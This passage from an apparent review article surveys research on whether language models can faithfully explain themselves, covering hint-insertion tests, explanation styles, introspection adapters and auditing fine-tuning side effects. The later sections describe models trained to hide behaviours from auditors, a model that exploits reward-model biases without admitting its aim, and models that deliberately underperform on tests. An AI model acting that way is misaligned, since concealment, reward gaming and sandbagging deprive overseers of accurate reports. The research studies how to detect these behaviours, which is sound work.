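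However, a copy of Qwen can easily predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question. Llama can't do this as well because it would often choose a different answer. Plunkett and colleagues raise the same concern about earlier research in which models predicted their own outputs. These predictions still help someone who wants to know whether the hint mattered, but the explainer could make them without any access to how the hint affected the original answer.

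### Influences on the model's answers

Cheah and colleagues trained models to mention what had influenced them. They used the insertion test with either a random word or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and balanced the data so that the insertion changed the answer in half the cases. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in two ways.

In supervised training, each model had to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed its decision. For random words, the correlation between the models' predictions and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when asked to explain their answers, the models still failed to mention the influences they could now detect, and often wrote something generic, such as that the word did not affect the decision.

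The yes-or-no loss does not reward a model for mentioning anything in an explanation, which makes this result less strange. A model can learn to answer and to explain without connecting the two tasks, as people can.

Reinforcement learning rewarded the explanations directly. Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions it. The reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M=I\\ 0 & \text{if } M\neq I\end{cases}$$

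The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and training reinforced the ones that did better than the others. Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention, reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen on random words. If the data are balanced and a model makes both kinds of mistake equally often, mention and influence agree in $(1+\text{Phi-CCT})/2$ of cases. A score of 0.54 then means about 77% agreement, compared with 50% for guessing.

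The scores for hints were higher, rising from near zero to 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. However, the paper gives the same pair of scores for the yes-or-no predictions and for the explanations, so one pair may be a copying error. It also gives the same best score, 0.69, for both methods on question sets not used in training.

Training the models to report one kind of influence hardly helped them report the other. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.18 on hints, or about 59% agreement, but Qwen showed no such transfer. Training on hints didn't help with random words. If the benefits office trained its model to disclose what a teacher or doctor had suggested, the letters might still leave out the effect of the northern office.

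### From one style of explanation to another

A report can also take different forms. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* used three. If a model classifies the sentence "I hate waking up early" as negative, it could explain this by naming the word "hate", blacking it out, or replacing it with "love" to reverse the classification.

To find the right word, the researchers blacked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's answer $\hat{y}$ fell:

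$$\text{influence}(w)=p(\hat{y}\mid x)-p(\hat{y}\mid x \text{ without } w)$$

If the model gives "negative" a probability of 95% with "hate" and 40% without it, the word has an influence of 0.55. The most influential word became the label. After training, a report passed the test if making the change that it described altered the model's answer. For a model with 13 billion weights that judged the sentiment of tweets, the pass rates were:

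| Style | Before training | After training on reports | After training on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% | 14.1% |
| Black it out | 11.0% | 20.4% | 8.0% |
| Replace it | 30.3% | 59.5% | 27.0% |

The last column shows that practice at the task doesn't improve the reports. The low pass rates are partly due to the test, since many answers don't depend on any single word. Even the words the researchers had measured as most influential changed the answer only about 30% of the time, so 25.5% is close to the highest pass rate possible from naming one word.

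Training in one style helped with the others. A model trained only to name the word also got better at blacking it out and replacing it, although the formats look quite different. Training helped less on other tasks. Training a model to name words in tweets raised its pass rate by 7 points on pairs of sentences and by 4 points on news articles, but training in the other two styles did not reliably help on other tasks.

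### Behaviour that researchers trained into the model

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made nearly 700 fine-tuned versions of a model and gave each one a known behaviour. One version mentioned tidal pools in any context, another always chose the cheapest home, and another added mistakes when asked to fix spelling. The researchers then trained a single extra adapter, $A$, to make any of these versions describe its own behaviour. If $\Delta_i$ is the change that gave version $i$ its behaviour, $x$ is a question such as whether it has any unusual characteristics, and $y$ is the correct description, the loss is

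$$\mathcal{L}(A)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Training changes only the adapter $A$. The questions are general and $A$ is the same for every version, so a correct description has to depend on $\Delta_i$.

In a second stage, the adapter produced several reports about held-back versions, and a language model scored each report from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the adapter to prefer reports that scored at least 7 over reports that scored at least two points lower. They also trained it to prefer the true description of each version over descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

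Larger models benefited more from the adapter. With only the first stage of training, the share of correct reports about new behaviours rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share was below 10% at every size. Training the adapter on more categories of behaviour also helped. For the 14-billion-weight model, the share rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven.

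The adapters did worse on models unlike those they were trained on. AuditBench is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, that the models were trained not to admit. For the 14-billion-weight Qwen, at best about 10% of reports were correct on average. With an adapter on a 70-billion-weight Llama, 50 of the 56 models gave a correct description at least once, but a person would still have to pick it out from the incorrect ones.

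One test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The model had 52 behaviours that served this aim. Across 100 questions, it reported two of them without the adapter and 16 with it, including one it had never been directly trained to perform. But it never reported that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model.

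Someone who knew the aim could predict the other 36 behaviours far better than someone who had only the list of 16. The adapter may have omitted the aim because each training example taught it to describe one behaviour, and none taught it to look for an aim that several behaviours share.

The adapter mostly reports what fine-tuning has changed. Its reports mentioned a behaviour 22–26% of the time when the researchers added it after training the adapter, but only 8–10% of the time when it was already in the starting model. They tested only two behaviours this way, but the difference matters to an auditor who wants to examine a finished model rather than compare two versions.

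Even a very small adapter, which acted on a single layer and could push the activations along only one direction, was 69% as effective as the full version. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information was already available in the model and that the adapter mainly helps bring it out. Single-layer adapters worked best around the middle of the network and worse in later layers, which fits the layer experiments of Atkinson and colleagues.

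### Side effects that nobody intended

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways its developers don't intend. For example, training on ordinary customer-service conversations might make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report such side effects.

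The researchers collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had published online. They gave each version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a language model scored the answers from 1 (refused) to 5 (fully complied). If a version's average score in a category was clearly higher than the original model's, the correct report for that category was "riskier". The other possible reports were "safer" and "unchanged".

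The researchers trained an ordinary introspection adapter and a new kind that they call delta-aware. At each layer, the delta-aware adapter receives the output of the original weights and the change due to fine-tuning as two separate inputs. They tested both on models from publishers who had supplied none of the training models. The shares of correct answers were:

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
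|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without an introspection adapter | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the commonest label | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The adapters did much better than the untrained models, but their advantage over always giving the same answer was much smaller. On new categories, the better adapter beat that strategy by less than one point for Gemma. The results were better on a measure that gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, with the delta-aware adapter beating the constant answer on new categories by 22 points for Qwen and 4 for Gemma.

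The probe, which only reads the model's activations, often did about as well as the adapters. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish a clear practical advantage for self-reports. Unlike a probe, however, an adapter can describe the change in words. In a separate test of longer reports, both adapters improved the scores in every comparison, although language models wrote the reference reports and did the judging.

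### How good are the measured answers?

A model that learns from inaccurate measurements may report them faithfully and still be wrong about itself. Li and colleagues examined 100 of their explainer's descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They attributed about 44% of these scores to poor labels and only about 27% to ordinary mistakes by the explainer. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", but its label described technical computing terms. The explainer described the feature more accurately, as phrases that compare or contrast ideas, but scored zero because its description didn't match the label.

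These random mistakes do limited damage, because they differ from one feature to the next and the explainer can learn the pattern that the good labels share. The explainer's descriptions predicted when a feature would be active slightly better than the labels did (45.1 against 43.3).

Systematic mistakes are more serious. Suppose a benefits model correctly applies both the age rule and the savings rule. It will still refuse the 63-year-old man if we lower only his savings or raise only his age. Someone who changed one fact at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Every case with two failed conditions would get the same wrong label, so more data would not help. Blacking out single words has this weakness too, since a model may still rate a review containing both "awful" and "terrible" as negative when only one of them is removed.

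The best protection is to test the reports against a different kind of measurement from the one that produced the labels. Li and colleagues did this by using the descriptions to predict activity. Plunkett and colleagues took their labels from the preferences they had assigned to the models, but scored the reports against the preferences the models actually used. They kept the two separate because common sense was a likely cause of any departure from the assigned preferences, and they didn't want a model to improve just by learning to report those departures.

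### Could the model be guessing?

A model can also improve its reports by learning which answers are common. Shenoy and colleagues found that when a model has none of the behaviours in the training set, their adapters often report made-up ones that tend to resemble the training examples. Adding a category of models with harmless roles to the training examples reduced correct reports on some of the AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter had learned to expect harmless behaviour.

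False reports make true ones less informative. The researchers applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, and 33.0% of the answers described something of the kind. On comparable models that don't do this, the figure was 15.8%. If an auditor thought it equally likely that a model was or wasn't underperforming, one such answer should raise the probability from 50% to only about 68%:

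$$\frac{0.330}{0.330+0.158}\approx 0.68$$

Good controls can show how much of a result comes from guessing. Random preferences keep a model from scoring well by guessing common answers, and balanced data keep it from scoring well by always giving the same answer. Another simple check is to compare the reports with a constant answer, as Yoshida and colleagues did, which often makes the results look less impressive.

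Researchers can also test a report by withholding the information it is supposed to depend on. Li and colleagues trained Qwen to predict the effect of swapped activations. Its accuracy was 64.0% when it was shown those activations and 59.9% when it was trained without them, because it could work out most of the answers from the text and the position of the swap. The version that was shown the activations did use them, but they account for little of its success on this task.

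### Does the training change what it describes?

Training a model to report on itself changes its weights, which may change the behaviour it reports. In the study of explanation styles, the accuracy of the 13-billion-weight model on news topics fell from 82% to 60% after one type of report training. This is a large drop, although the paper describes the models' accuracy as largely preserved. It could also inflate the pass rates, because a model that has become less sure of its answers will change them more easily when a word is removed.

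Cheah and colleagues face a similar problem. They measured which insertions influenced the original model and kept those labels throughout training. They note that the model's decisions may have drifted towards the old labels, so some of the improvement may not come from better explanations. Measuring the influences again at every step would prevent this but take more computation. The explanations also became shorter, especially when the model detected no influence, but the researchers found no sign that it was copying more of the question to raise its chance of mentioning the right word.

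Li and colleagues avoided the problem by training only the explainer and keeping the original model fixed. They acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because the explainer is no longer identical to the model it explains. An introspection adapter offers a similar compromise, since engineers can attach it to ask the model questions and remove it afterwards.

This works well for an auditor who wants to question a model before approving it. It would not improve the letters from the benefits office, because the model that writes them would not have the adapter. To make the letters more accurate, engineers would have to train that model and then retest how age, savings and the other conditions affect its decisions.
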